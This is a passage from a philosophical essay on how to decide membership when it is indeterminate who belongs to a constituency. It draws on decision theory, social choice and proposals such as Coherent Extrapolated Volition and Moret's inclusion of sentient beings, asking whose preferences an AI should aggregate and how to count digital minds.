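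A bolder answer is what Williams calls mind-making. When Alpha acts, he really makes up his mind that he is Omega, or that he is not, although he knows that nothing favours one belief over the other. Each sharpening also assumes that Alpha will act rationally later. If he is Omega, he will therefore invest after the delay, which makes delaying worth 101. If he is not, he will reject, which makes delaying worth −89, so delaying is now best on both sharpenings. But each sharpening treats as certain a future choice that Alpha knows has only a 50% chance. Williams is attracted to this reading but does not want the rest of his theory to depend on it.

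Mind-making suits a person better than an institution. An electoral official can apply a voting age of 18 without believing that anyone becomes mature on their 18th birthday. The council in the example likewise needs to act consistently, but its members don't all have to believe that fish count.

The theory also distinguishes choosing at random from tossing a coin. If the broker paid Alpha a fee of 1 to let a coin decide, tossing it would be worth 56 or −94, the same values Elga calculated for delaying. Unlike delaying, the toss leaves Alpha no later choice to make rationally, so the theory forbids it. Likewise, on every sharpening where A or B wins outright, declaring that winner is better than tossing a coin between them.

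### Three families of answer

In *Indeterminate Oughts* (2017), Williams compares his approach with its rivals using a moral example. A voter told Mary at a party that she would vote for her, but has since learned that Fred's policies are much better. The voter remembers exactly what she said, but her words were ambiguous and she was fairly drunk, so it is indeterminate whether she made a promise. If promises are binding, it is also indeterminate whether she ought to vote for Mary.

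One family of theories treats this as ordinary uncertainty. Epistemicists, for example, can assign a probability to her having promised. Williams's main objection is that Timothy Williamson's epistemicism ties a word's boundary to how people use it, but the boundaries of moral words such as "permissible" do not seem to move when usage changes. If travellers found a planet where people applied "permissible" according to a different moral theory, they would think they disagreed with those people about what was permissible, not that the word had another meaning there.

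The force of this objection depends on how a constituency's membership criterion is worded. If a member is a being whose preferences ought to count, "member" is a moral term and the objection applies. The objection is much weaker if a member is anyone who lives in the town, since people elsewhere could easily use "lives in" a little differently.

Williams thinks the most promising theory in this family is one that Elizabeth Barnes and Ross Cameron apply to the future. They hold that it can be unsettled in the world itself whether floods will stop the trains tomorrow, but that we should still treat the question as ordinary uncertainty. The comparison with borderline members is imperfect, because tomorrow's events will settle whether the trains run, but it may never be settled whether an octopus is a member.

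Another family revises classical logic or its account of truth. Williams illustrates it with a bower bird that values blue objects. The bird can peck to the right and create one clearly blue object, or to the left and create two borderline ones. Its goal could be to have as many blue things as possible, or as many things as possible of which it is *true* that they are blue. These goals are normally equivalent, but they come apart if borderline statements have unusual truth values:

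- If borderline statements are neither true nor false, pecking left adds nothing to the second total, and the bird should peck right.
- If they are both true and false, pecking left adds two, and the bird should peck left.
- If truth comes in degrees and the bird adds up the degrees, it should peck left when each object is blue to degree 0.6, and right when each is blue to degree 0.4.

Applied to a vote, these three theories could support excluding borderline members, including them, and giving them fractional votes. They also offer a reply to the argument against always excluding borderline members. Someone who thinks that borderline statements are neither true nor false could say that a vote should count only those beings of which it is true that they are members, rather than all the members. But this rule would take away the divided party branch's vote, because it is not true of either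 committee that it is the original branch. Anyone who adopts the rule needs to explain why a branch should lose its vote just because no one can say which committee it is.

The first two theories have a further problem when permissibility is indeterminate. Suppose someone has promised to bring the bower bird something blue, and has a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork. The spoon is clearly the better choice. But these theories permit the fork too, because they have to permit acts whose permissibility is indeterminate to avoid forbidding every act in some cases. A degree theorist can recommend whichever act is permissible to the highest degree, which here is bringing the spoon. Williams therefore considers degree theory the best of this family.

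Mind-making belongs to the third family. It keeps classical logic and assumes that one sharpening is correct, but that it is indeterminate which one. An act is permissible unless it is determinately wrong. Williams defends this by arguing that anyone who criticised the voter for choosing Mary would have to claim that she made no promise, and that claim is no better supported than the voter's own judgement. So anyone who stays neutral on the indeterminate question cannot criticise the voter.

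She may still feel uneasy. She now believes she promised, and that voting for Fred would have been wrong, yet she could just as easily have decided the other way. Williams thinks good people avoid such unreliable ways of deciding when they can, which explains why they would bring the bird the spoon. For the same reason, organisers should always choose a robust winner when there is one. When there isn't, they could look for another proposal that would win on every sharpening before picking a sharpening arbitrarily.

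### Options that no one should choose

Immunity from neutral criticism is harder to secure than Williams supposed. In *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*, Bales (2017) imagines that Alice is about to enter the Cabinet and that a person called After-Alice will come out. Alice can choose Wealth, which gives After-Alice $20,000; Pittance, which gives After-Alice $1; or Generous, in which After-Alice watches Alice's brother Bob receive $100,000. Alice hates Bob and would rather he stayed poor, but if she were there to watch, family duty would make her value his money as much as her own.

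If After-Alice is Alice, Generous is best, then Wealth, then Pittance. If After-Alice is someone else, Generous is worst, and Wealth and Pittance are equally good because Alice doesn't care about a stranger's money. Each option is best or joint best on exactly one sharpening, so Williams's approach permits Pittance. But Wealth is at least as good as Pittance on both sharpenings and better on one. Bales calls an option like Pittance "indeterminacy-dominated" and points out that a critic can object to it without taking a side on whether Alice survives.

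Bales finds an implicit view in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* that there is no fact about whether to choose an indeterminately permissible option. The example also counts against this view, because there is clearly a reason not to choose Pittance.

Bales proposes two replacements, Modest and Cardinal Hedging, and leaves readers to choose between them. Under Modest, an option is acceptable if it is best on at least one sharpening and is not dominated. Under Cardinal Hedging, people should add up each option's value on all the sharpenings and choose the one with the highest total.

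A made-up decision about a harbour shows how these principles differ. A council wants the greatest total welfare, but it is indeterminate whether all fish belong to the constituency or none do. Careful dredging costs no more than careless dredging and harms fewer fish.

| Option | Total without fish | Total with fish | Sum of the two | Principles that allow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless dredging | 10 | −10 | 0 | Caprice |
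| Careful dredging | 10 | −6 | 4 | Caprice, Modest |
| Partial dredging | 7 | −1 | 6 | Cardinal Hedging |
| No dredging | 0 | 0 | 0 | Caprice, Modest |

Careless dredging is as good as careful dredging if fish don't count, and worse if they do. A council that has decided to exclude fish should still spare them when doing so makes no one else worse off. It can follow the sharpening that excludes fish and use the one that includes them to break ties.

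Partial dredging is harder to judge, because it is second best on both sharpenings. Williams forbids this kind of compromise. In his example, doctors treat a patient who is borderline between life and death. An expensive treatment is best if the patient is alive, and no treatment is best if the patient is dead. If the doctors were merely uncertain, a cheap and mediocre treatment might be a sensible hedge. But if it is indeterminate whether the patient is alive, the cheap treatment is wrong on every sharpening, so on Williams's theory they must choose one of the other two.

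Under uncertainty, a cautious choice can be reasonable even though it is certain not to be the best. Cardinal Hedging permits compromise by treating indeterminacy in much the same way. Bales considered a simpler rule that allows any option that is not dominated, but found it too permissive. Suppose Bertha can take $100 before she enters the Cabinet, have After-Bertha receive $1,000, or have each receive $50.01. Compared with taking the $100, splitting the money gains two cents if Bertha is After-Bertha and loses $49.99 if she isn't. The simpler rule allows the split. Cardinal Hedging adds up each option's payoffs across the two cases, giving $200, $1,000 and $150.03, and recommends the $1,000.

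Cardinal Hedging can weigh large losses against small gains, which is an advantage when officials have to answer to people on both sides. But it brings back the difficulties of fractional votes. If we measure an option's value by its number of votes and weight all sharpenings equally, adding up the values across sharpenings gives each borderline member a weight equal to the share of sharpenings that admit it. In the vote between A and B, an average of five borderline members enter, so B wins by 53 to 52. Bales also allows people to weight sharpenings differently, and A would win if those that admit few borderline members had enough extra weight.

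### When the chooser is a public body

Alpha's choice affects only Alpha, or perhaps Alpha and Omega, but a public body chooses on behalf of people who may suspect its motives. In *Moral Indeterminacy, Normative Powers and Convention*, Dougherty (2016) argues that this suspicion is why many people prefer to toss a coin when two claims are equally good. A coin is no less arbitrary than an official's whim, but everyone can see that it is unbiased. Even an honest official may be unsure whether her choice was arbitrary, especially if it affects her own interests.

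A public body has good reason to ignore Williams's preference for choosing at random over tossing a coin. If the head of an electoral commission privately picked a sharpening that made A win, B's supporters couldn't tell this from cheating. Williams correctly points out that tossing a coin doesn't commit anyone to a sharpening, so someone who tosses one could still fall for the buyback. But a commission can announce beforehand that the toss will select a sharpening and that it will apply the same one in later votes.

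Equal treatment is another reason for a public body to settle on one line. If registrars made a fresh arbitrary choice for every applicant, two equally mature 15-year-olds could get different answers. Williams's record of live sharpenings would keep each registrar consistent, but different registrars could still start with different choices, so they need a shared written rule. A fixed age applies the same test to everyone, and anyone can check the result, though it still separates people born a day apart and some who are equally mature.

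People also need to know in advance where the line is. Candidates need to know whose support to seek, and parents may need time to arrange a proxy for a child. Above all, officials should fix the line before they know how the borderline members would vote, so that nobody can draw it to pick the winner.

A published line may even change what people are obliged to do. Dougherty imagines a neighbourhood where it is indeterminate whether a party still noisy at 11.30pm has gone on too late. If the residents unanimously agree that noise may continue until midnight, they give up their right to complain before then and take on a duty to stop at that time. They could do the same without a meeting if everyone came to accept midnight as the local custom and knew that the others did too. *Moral powers and the moral community* (Cruft 2023) discusses Henry Richardson's broader view that a moral community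 can settle what is right where its existing norms leave this indeterminate.

Dougherty's account works less well for borderline members, because people can give up only their own claims. If a fetus is a borderline person, a community cannot make abortion determinately permissible by agreeing to allow it, because the moral reasons against it don't come from the community's claims. The community can agree not to punish anyone for abortion, or it can take on a duty to protect the fetus. Dougherty does not conclude that communities should always choose protection, since protection would take away a freedom that matters greatly to many women.

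A line that excludes borderline members of a constituency can settle how officials should count the votes, but not whether the excluded beings have a legitimate complaint. A line that includes them gives the clear members a duty to count them, but it also dilutes the clear members' votes and could change the result. So the difference between giving up claims and taking on duties gives organisers a reason to keep considering the interests of those they exclude, but it doesn't show that they should include every borderline member.

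Agreement is also rarely unanimous. Dougherty thinks a convention binds an opposing minority if that minority accepts majority decisions on such matters. An unjust convention may bind nobody, even if the people it oppresses have come to accept it. When the convention is about who may vote, appealing to the majority restarts the regress, because we must first decide whose votes count. Existing voters may also gain by keeping others out.

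That is a reason to allow the line to be revised, although Williams's record of live sharpenings never restores one that Alpha has removed. A council might learn more about fish, hear a better argument for including them, or discover that it drew the original line to suit a few landowners. The risk is that it will revise the line whenever a different one would be more profitable. It can reduce this risk by reviewing the line at fixed intervals, announcing any change before the next set of proposals is known, and applying the change only to later decisions.

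Even then, the council may have to honour commitments it made under the old line. If it had begun to exclude fish after spending 10 on the fish pass, selling the site would have brought the townspeople 5, which they would forgo if the council kept the pass. But a council that sold it would have lost 5 overall without benefiting anyone, wherever the line falls.

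## Whose preferences an AI serving humanity would aggregate

The designers of a very powerful AI might have to choose whose preferences it serves before they switch it on. They might not get a second chance, whereas a council can redraw a bad line at its next review. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, one of the best-known proposals, Yudkowsky (2004) argues that such an AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, and then act on the wishes they shared.

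Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. The AI would make similar adjustments to a detailed model of each person's mind, adding knowledge and time to think, and moving the model closer to the person they wish to be. It would also model how people would influence one another as they matured, since nobody forms their views alone.

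Extrapolated wishes "cohere" when many people's wishes agree strongly and few people strongly disagree. This differs from a majority vote, because a strong and settled preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. Blocking an outcome would take less agreement than steering the world towards one. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later page on the proposal, uses pizza as its example of a divided wish. Nearly everyone would want the AI to stop a machine from turning them into paperclips, but people might never agree on toppings, so the AI would leave pizza alone.

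The constituency of this aggregation rule is its extrapolation base, the set of beings whose minds the AI models. Yudkowsky's base is all existing humans. Although the AI can leave questions such as pizza toppings unsettled, it needs a settled base, because it has to know whose minds to model before it can find out whether their extrapolated preferences cohere.

### Yudkowsky's case for starting with living humans

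Yudkowsky argues that an AI that starts with only human preferences can still include other animals later if that is right. He suggests that the programmers start with the billions of people alive and let those people's extrapolated preferences determine whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. He thinks moral growth might lead people to see keeping chimpanzees in cages as a crime, in which case the AI would discover this and act on it. Including other mammals from the start could make a mistake permanent.

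This argument works only if extrapolated humans would correct a base that included only humans. Most of them might prefer to leave chimpanzees out, while most members of a base that already included chimpanzees might prefer to keep them in. Extrapolation would then leave the same regress that arises in votes on who may vote.

Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions might lead to different stable results, and that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." But he argues on Arbital that if extrapolated humans would not choose to include mammals, then including them was not right in the first place. This follows from his view that what is right, for any speaker, is what that speaker's extrapolated mind would want. Someone who rejects this view can think that even wise and well-informed humans might treat chimpanzees unjustly.

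The argument also depends on there being an answer for extrapolated people to find. If it is indeterminate whether an octopus belongs, people could learn every relevant fact and still prefer different sharpenings of who counts. Their wishes would then fail to cohere, and because the procedure makes changes only when people agree, the base would stay as the programmers had set it.

Yudkowsky also argues that animals' extrapolated wishes might be alarming. Animals could outvote humans and choose a world where they were all-powerful and ruled over other, suffering animals. Extending the base to every intelligent species in the universe might bring in wishes as alien as those of an ichneumon wasp, whose young eat caterpillars alive. The forum post *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* also asserts that most animals, if empowered to reflect, would develop values very different from ours.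 Nobody has evidence about what an extrapolated octopus would want, so these possibilities are only a reason for caution.

A few hostile members could do great damage under some ways of combining wishes. In one version of the proposal, members bargain over the future, and if they fail to agree, a member picked at random becomes dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out a flaw, which Yudkowsky acknowledged in a note added to the Arbital page in 2023. Suppose 1% of members genuinely want to create a hell for everyone else. The others value hell at −100 and the best possible future at +1. If bargaining fails, they can expect at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would therefore accept a deal they value at 0, in which the hostile 1% take all the resources in return for not creating hell.

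This danger supports a narrow base only if outsiders are more likely than humans to have such wishes. It is also a reason to change the bargaining rule, whoever is in the base. A commenter on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, a forum post about fanatics under this rule, asks why the designers shouldn't exclude the fanatics, then notes that excluding people makes it harder to agree on what the AI should do.

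Yudkowsky notices that the risks of making a mistake permanent and of alarming wishes would also justify a much narrower scheme, in which the AI's builders extrapolate only their own wishes and let those decide whether to include everyone else. He argues against this scheme on grounds of fairness and the danger of a fight over who controls the AI. "Everyone alive" is a Schelling point, an option that people can converge on because it stands out. If Alice demanded that the AI follow her wishes instead of Bob's, Carol and Dennis would have no reason to support her, but all four could accept a rule that counts everyone.

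Animals are not part of this agreement, because they can neither support the project nor become angry about it. People who care about animals can still use some of their own influence to protect them. Yudkowsky thinks a small minority that strongly opposed cruelty might well prevail, since few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could meet human needs. That minority would have less influence left for its other concerns, which Yudkowsky considers fair to the people who don't share its view.

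### When the base mistreats outsiders

Yudkowsky admits that extrapolated humans could turn out to be selfish. Suppose 90% of them would approve of a world in which humans had rights but could create and hurt artificial people. The victims' own preferences would not be counted, and the objections of the other 10% might not be enough to protect them.

The Arbital page proposes a check with several steps:

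1. The AI extrapolates everyone's wishes.
2. It extrapolates the wishes of the project's contributors, weighted by how much they contributed. They may approve or reject the result for everyone, but cannot edit it.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates humanity again, leaving out the parts of people's extrapolated minds that would ignore others' wishes and welfare if they had unchecked power.
4. The contributors vote again, and if they reject this result too, the AI shuts down safely.

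The check protects borderline members only if the contributors care about them. It also adds another group with a vague boundary. A programmer who worked on the project for ten years is clearly a contributor and someone who never heard of it clearly isn't, but it may be indeterminate whether a person who once fixed a minor bug in a library the project used is one.

### People who are still alive

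Yudkowsky also leaves out the dead. His example is the physicist Leo Szilard, whose wishes would probably be far less alien than an animal's. But including only the living covers everyone in the current political process. A large majority of extrapolated people could still include Szilard later if they thought it fair, and he could not object to the delay.

Very young children, tribes who have never heard of AI and cryonics patients can't affect the project either, yet Yudkowsky includes them all, provided the cryonics patients are retrievable. Cryonics companies preserve people at very low temperatures after legal death in the hope that future technology will revive them. He gives four reasons:

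- Ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring the dead.
- These people will actually be present in the future that the AI shapes.
- Their relatives might take offence if the AI ignored them.
- Including them keeps the boundary simple.

Only the last two reasons clearly favour humans over animals. Many animals alive today are powerless and will be present in the AI's future, at least for a while.

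The boundary of "people who are still alive" is also unclear. A fetus at 36 weeks is alive and human, but people disagree about whether it is already one of these people. About 130 million babies are born each year, so roughly 30 million fetuses are in the last twelve weeks of pregnancy at any time. A patient near brain death may be neither clearly alive nor clearly dead.

Whether future doctors could revive a cryonics patient is partly an unknown fact about technology. But if they recovered only half of the patient's memories, it might be indeterminate whether the person who woke up was the patient, much as it is indeterminate whether Alpha survives the Cabinet.

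"Existing humans" also needs a date. With around 250 births and 120 deaths every minute, choosing noon instead of one o'clock changes the membership by more than 20,000 people. An arbitrary but public cutoff would solve this, since nobody is likely to care much which minute the programmers choose. But many people care intensely about fetuses, so a cutoff meant to prevent political fights would start one over whether to count them. Thirty million fetuses equal only about 0.4% of the world's population, but that fight could do more harm than including them would.

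Including infants in the base raises another difficulty. In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky worries that an AI which extrapolated a six-month-old's mind in isolation might never lead it towards ordinary human adulthood. The expectation that infants will become adults comes from their genes and parents, and is absent from their psychology at that age. He also asks about people with brain damage and Alzheimer's disease, whose own volitions might be too simple to want what others would call a rescue. So the programmers have to choose how some members would develop as well as decide that they belong, and that choice could determine what those members turn out to want.

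### Other lines people could agree on

A commenter on the Arbital page denies that giving everyone alive equal weight is an obvious point of agreement, and lists some alternatives. The table adds borderline cases to that list.

| Proposed weighting | Where membership or weight could be indeterminate |
|---|---|
| Equal weight for each living person | Fetuses, patients near brain death |
| Equal weight for every creature an AI could plausibly extrapolate | Octopuses, insects |
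| Weight according to current influence in the world | How to compare money, office and fame |
| Equal weight for every human who has ever lived | Early ancestors, since there was no exact first human |
| Weight for the people who would have existed in future generations | Which of many possible generations to count |

The commenter argues that if the aim is to avoid conflict, the natural approach is to give each individual enough influence that they have no reason to sabotage the project. Equal weights would drastically cut the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator, the people best placed to cause trouble. The commenter also imagines becoming dictator of the world tomorrow and trying to be fair. Either redistributing everything equally or leaving everything as it was would provoke justified objections.

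This comment exposes a tension in Yudkowsky's appeal to agreement. If he wants to prevent conflict, powerful people should get more weight, and infants should count only as far as their relatives would object to excluding them. If he wants fairness to beings who can't defend themselves, it is hard to see why only humans should count. Giving living humans equal weight draws on both aims but doesn't follow from either.

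### The case for including every sentient being

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret starts from fairness to powerless beings. Moret's alternative base contains all present and future sentient beings, meaning those that can have good or bad experiences. It would include farmed animals, wild animals and possible digital minds.

Moret compares a base of only humans with two bases that almost everyone would reject, one containing only the chief executive of the laboratory that builds the AI and the other containing only men. The people left out might still do well if the chief executive, or men in general, came to care about them after enough reflection. But we wouldn't want their interests to depend on this when we could include them directly. Moret thinks animals should not have to depend on human goodwill either.

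Moret argues that depending on people's extrapolated wishes for protection is riskier for animals than for other humans, because people tend to care more about those who are similar and close to them. Factory farming is part of the evidence for this tendency. If men had kept women in such conditions for the pleasure of eating them, few people would trust men's extrapolated wishes to protect women.

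Moret is especially worried about suffering on an astronomical scale. A civilisation guided by human wishes might spread wild animals to other planets because people enjoy nature, or run detailed simulations of evolution that contained suffering minds. Animals and digital minds are more exposed to this than humans, because wild animals reproduce in bad conditions without anyone's help, digital minds may be easy to copy, and it can be hard to tell whether either is suffering. Moret argues that directly counting these beings' wishes would make such outcomes much less likely, because the victims would oppose them more strongly than they could want almost anything else.

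At each moment, the AI would serve the sentient beings then alive, and it would add new beings once they exist, before making its next decision. Moret rejects the simpler goal of satisfying whoever will exist after the AI acts, because the AI could meet that goal by creating huge numbers of minds that are easy to please.

Moret answers several objections:

- **Predators might vote for violence.** Their prey would vote against it, and Moret thinks a victim's wish to escape intense suffering would weigh more than a predator's wish to hunt.
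- **Most people would vote against the proposal.** This assumes that only humans have a claim to representation. Moret replies that the all-affected interests principle clearly applies to every sentient being.
- **Existing humans make a simpler base.** Extrapolating a single person would be simpler still, and nobody thinks it would be better.
- **Extrapolation would replace us.** Roman Yampolskiy argues that imposing the values of a vastly enhanced humanity would mean the end of the present one. Moret replies that the AI would enhance only its models of our minds, and that the enhanced models would be unlikely to recommend killing everybody.

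The reply about predators is plausible for wishes about suffering, but extrapolated animals would have a say in many other decisions too. Moret admits that we have no idea what a squirrel's extrapolated wishes would be like. Unlike a human infant, an octopus has no ordinary path to becoming an adult with opinions about the future, so a programmer would have to choose how to turn it into a being that could form a view about, say, space travel. Two equally reasonable choices might produce opposite views, which would make this borderline member's preferences indeterminate too.

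Moret might also accept too quickly that including animals' interests requires extrapolating their wishes. David Miller distinguishes between having a say and having one's interests considered. On that distinction, a designer could forbid the AI to cause animals severe suffering without adding them to the base. Yudkowsky would object that this lets programmers write their own moral views into the AI. He says that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three of them wrong. But leaving out such a rule also has moral consequences, mostly for beings that had no say in the decision.

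Moret proposes including every entity with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, since some chance of harming it is worse than none. But if an octopus's sentience is indeterminate rather than unknown, there may be no such chance to estimate. The closest rule for indeterminate cases would be to include any being that at least one sharpening includes. This is Alpha's pattern of always accepting, and it needs a defence that doesn't rely on probabilities.

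Moret does not conclude that designers should definitely adopt the wider base. An AI meant to care about digital minds might create vast numbers of them and, through a small error, fail to notice that they were suffering. A worse error could reverse the AI's goal, so that it maximised what sentient beings most want to avoid. People who strongly prefer a human base might also react against the proposal in ways that leave animals worse off than if nobody had made it.

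### Standing, stakeholders and principals

Choosing the base is one instance of a choice that every method of combining people's values requires. Baum (2020) divides the design of an AI that follows society's views into three sets of decisions:

- Standing: whose views to include
- Measurement: how to identify those views
- Aggregation: how to combine them into one view that guides the AI

Baum argues that society has no single aggregate view for an AI to find, because different decisions about standing, measurement and aggregation produce different results. Designers have to make these decisions at the start and can't leave them to the AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) draws on Baum's paper and likewise concludes that social choice processes seem unable to settle questions of standing. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik,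 2025; a different Baum) argues that combining people's opinions cannot replace moral judgement and only moves it elsewhere, often where it is hard to see. Such a judgement can be hidden in the list of people whose opinions are included.

Developers who train language models on human feedback also have to decide whose preferences count. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) starts from a "stakeholder population", the people an AI system will affect and whose preferences its developers would therefore ideally consider. This is a version of the all-affected interests principle. Since developers can rarely ask everyone, they could draw a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let stakeholders elect representatives or delegate their say to others. Instead, developers have often recruited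 evaluators through online labour platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, whose workers are clearly not a representative sample of the people an AI affects.

A footnote extends the population to small children and non-human animals, who might need "dedicated others" to represent them. But somebody has to decide who is in a population before a sample can represent it. If octopuses are included, the developers have to decide how many of the sampled places go to the octopuses' representatives, because no sampling method can determine that number.

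Conitzer and colleagues also give an example in which the choice of aggregation rule changes the winner. Of 23 voters, four rank the options A>B>C, four A>C>B, nine B>C>A, four C>A>B and two C>B>A. The Borda count elects C and instant runoff elects A. Majorities also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The ranked pairs rule resolves this cycle by discarding the narrowest majority, which prefers A to B by 12 to 11, and so elects B. The last column of the table adds two borderline members, who both rank B>C>A.

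| Rule | Winner among the 23 voters | Winner with two borderline members added |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | C | B |
| Instant runoff | A | B |
| Ranked pairs | B | B |

All three rules agree when the two newcomers are included. The developers' decision about whether to count these two borderline members could matter more than their choice of the fairest rule.

Other researchers doubt that an AI has a single population of stakeholders to serve. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, borrows a framework from economics, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent whose actions may not serve the principal's interests. The AI system is the agent, and its principals may include the company that built it, its users and the people it affects. LaCroix argues that calling a system "aligned" means little until we know for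 whom it is aligned. Even a completely transparent system that performs nearly perfectly could serve one group of principals at the expense of another.

LaCroix's example of predictive policing shows how people can lose their standing in practice. Police forces use software trained on biased arrest records, and the communities it harms most have the least opportunity to correct it. LaCroix recommends institutions that let affected people contest how an AI system works. This could help people developers have overlooked. But LaCroix's framework assumes that principals are human, and a borderline member that can't complain would need someone with the authority to complain on its behalf.

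People may try to change the makeup of whatever population developers choose. Baum, in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that someone who wanted to influence an AI that aggregates society's values could alter who makes up society, for example through fertility policy or even genocide. This would be much easier if people could manufacture beings whose membership in society is borderline.

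### Four policies for one borderline group

Designers who can't settle whether a group belongs in the base of preferences could let a narrower base decide, include doubtful groups widely, act only on results that hold whether or not the group is included, or keep the base open to revision. For example, suppose an AI has to decide whether to permit octopus farms, and that humans' extrapolated wishes for the farms have a total strength of 10 units a year, while octopuses' extrapolated wishes against them have a total strength of 40.

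A designer might later conclude that octopuses should have been included in the base or excluded from it. Research could reveal that there was a fact about their consciousness all along, or philosophers could find a decisive argument for one criterion. The table shows what would go wrong under each conclusion. If the question stays indeterminate, each column shows only how a policy looks on one sharpening, and neither shows how bad the policy actually is.

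| Policy | If octopuses should have been in | If octopuses should have been out |
|---|---|---|
| Let a narrow base decide | Farms open, and octopuses lose 40 a year so that humans can gain 10 | Little goes wrong |
| Include widely | Farms stay closed, but octopuses' other wishes might still be alarming | Humans lose 10 a year and share control of everything else too |
| Act only on robust results | Any farms that already exist stay open | New farms never open |
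| Keep the base revisable | Harm continues until the revision, and some of it may be permanent | Humans pay for caution that turns out to be unnecessary |

**Letting a narrow base decide** is Yudkowsky's policy. It gives octopuses some protection, because humans who oppose the farms count for as much as humans who want them. If the opponents' wishes had a total strength of more than 10, the farms would stay closed. But the octopuses' loss of 40 would count only as far as humans cared about it, and the better the farms hid their conditions, the more the policy would depend on the extrapolation working as intended. If octopuses should have been excluded, the policy gets the constituency right and protects them only as far as humans want it to.

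Moret's policy of including widely prevents the farms. But if octopuses should have been excluded, their membership affects every other decision as well. A rule broad enough to admit octopuses on slight grounds may also admit insects. By a common estimate there are around 20 quadrillion ants, more than two million for each human, so ants would outweigh humanity even if each had a millionth of a person's weight. Removing a group later could also be difficult, because its members' preferences would count in the decision to remove them.

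**Act only on robust results.** The farms are the better option if octopuses don't count and the worse one if they do, so the AI would neither open nor close them. This favors whatever already exists, since inaction lets operating farms continue and keeps new ones from opening. The policy does give the AI a reason to look for better options, such as a food that people liked just as much and that harmed no octopuses. Switching to it would be at least as good on both sharpenings and better on one. But nearly everything a powerful AI did would affect some borderline group, such as insects or fetuses, so it might find few options that were best wherever the line was drawn. Yudkowsky would have a young AI suspend its work or consult a programmer when extrapolated wishes were too chaotic to read, but an AI that did the same for every borderline species would spend most of its time waiting.

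The designers should keep the base revisable, but they would still have to choose where to start. Suppose they review the base after five years. If they start with humans alone and octopuses should have been included, the farms will have caused a net loss of 30 a year, or 150 in total. If they start with octopuses included and octopuses should have been left out, humans will have missed out on 10 a year, or 50 in total. Starting with the wider base therefore risks the smaller loss in this example. If the farms were worth 30 a year to humans, wrongly starting with the narrow base would lose 50 and wrongly starting with the wider one would lose 150, so the narrow base would risk the smaller loss. The two losses are equal when the farms are worth 20 a year, half of what octopuses lose. This comparison treats the two sharpenings as equally important, as Bales's Cardinal Hedging does, and someone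 who rejects that rule needs another reason for choosing a starting point.

The designers would also have to choose who may revise the base. If only its current members can, octopuses left out at the start still depend on human goodwill. If the programmers can, they may be tempted to keep changing the base until the AI does what they want. Yudkowsky compares it to gerrymandering when programmers search through many definitions of humanity's wishes for one that suits them, and he would allow about three attempts. He would let programmers switch the AI off before its final launch but not steer it. An outside body that could not see how each candidate base would change the AI's plans would be less open to this temptation.

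Adding an excluded group later also requires that the group still exists. If the AI destroyed the octopuses' habitat in the first year and they died out, including them in the fifth would achieve nothing. An AI that can revise who counts therefore needs a separate rule against permanently harming borderline groups. That rule would limit what the AI could do for humans even if octopuses turned out not to count.

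## Borderline members that can be made or copied

Organisers can at least estimate how many octopuses, fetuses and patients near brain death there are, even when it is indeterminate whether any of them counts. With AI systems, the number may be indeterminate too, and anyone with enough hardware can increase it. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes digital minds as still largely hypothetical. It defines them by observable traits that make a system look like a being whose interests matter, because it is easier to tell whether a system has these traits than whether its interests really do matter.

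### Counting the members in one chatbot

A company that runs a chatbot may have one trained model, many chips running it, and thousands of users who each have a separate conversation with it. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, ask which of these things, if any, we should regard as a mind. The candidates include:

- **The model.** The philosopher David Chalmers objects that a model is an abstract function, which doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently from one conversation to the next.
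- **The physical instance**, meaning the hardware that runs the model. But a company may send successive messages in one conversation to servers in New York, Texas and California, and one chip can handle several conversations at once.
- **The virtual instance**, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware.
- **The thread**, meaning the whole conversation, even if the company switches to another model partway through. Chalmers prefers this view.
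- **The forward pass**, a single run of the calculation that produces one token (a word or part of a word). Birch thinks that only forward passes and physical implementations could plausibly be conscious, because so little connects one pass to the next.

Beckmann and Butlin reply to Birch that a model carries much more than the transcript from one step to the next. When Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, processes its 101st token, it draws on 64,000 links to the previous 100. They therefore favour the virtual instance over the other candidates listed here, but they also take seriously two views based on personas, the characters that models adopt. According to *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah propose giving moral consideration to the Assistant persona rather than the underlying model.

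What the organisers count as one AI can decide a vote. Suppose the clear members again split 52 to 48 for A. A company is running two models on 200 chips. The models are holding 5,000 conversations, 500 of which have moved from one model to the other, and each conversation has produced 300 tokens so far. The organisers give each AI a weight of 0.01, and every AI prefers B.

| What counts as one AI | Number of AIs | Total for B | Winner |
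|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 2 | 48.02 | A |
| Chip | 200 | 50 | A |
| Thread | 5,000 | 98 | B |
| Virtual instance | 5,500 | 103 | B |
| Forward pass | 1.5 million | 15,048 | B |

Beckmann and Butlin accept that there may be no single, clearly correct answer. If so, a sharpening has to fix the unit of counting as well as the boundary. A natural penumbral constraint is that if one of two identical copies belongs, so does the other. But this doesn't settle whether they are two members or one member running twice. Copies also diverge. Two conversations that start from the same point become less alike with every message, and there may be no message at which one being becomes two.

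### What an AI would need in order to belong

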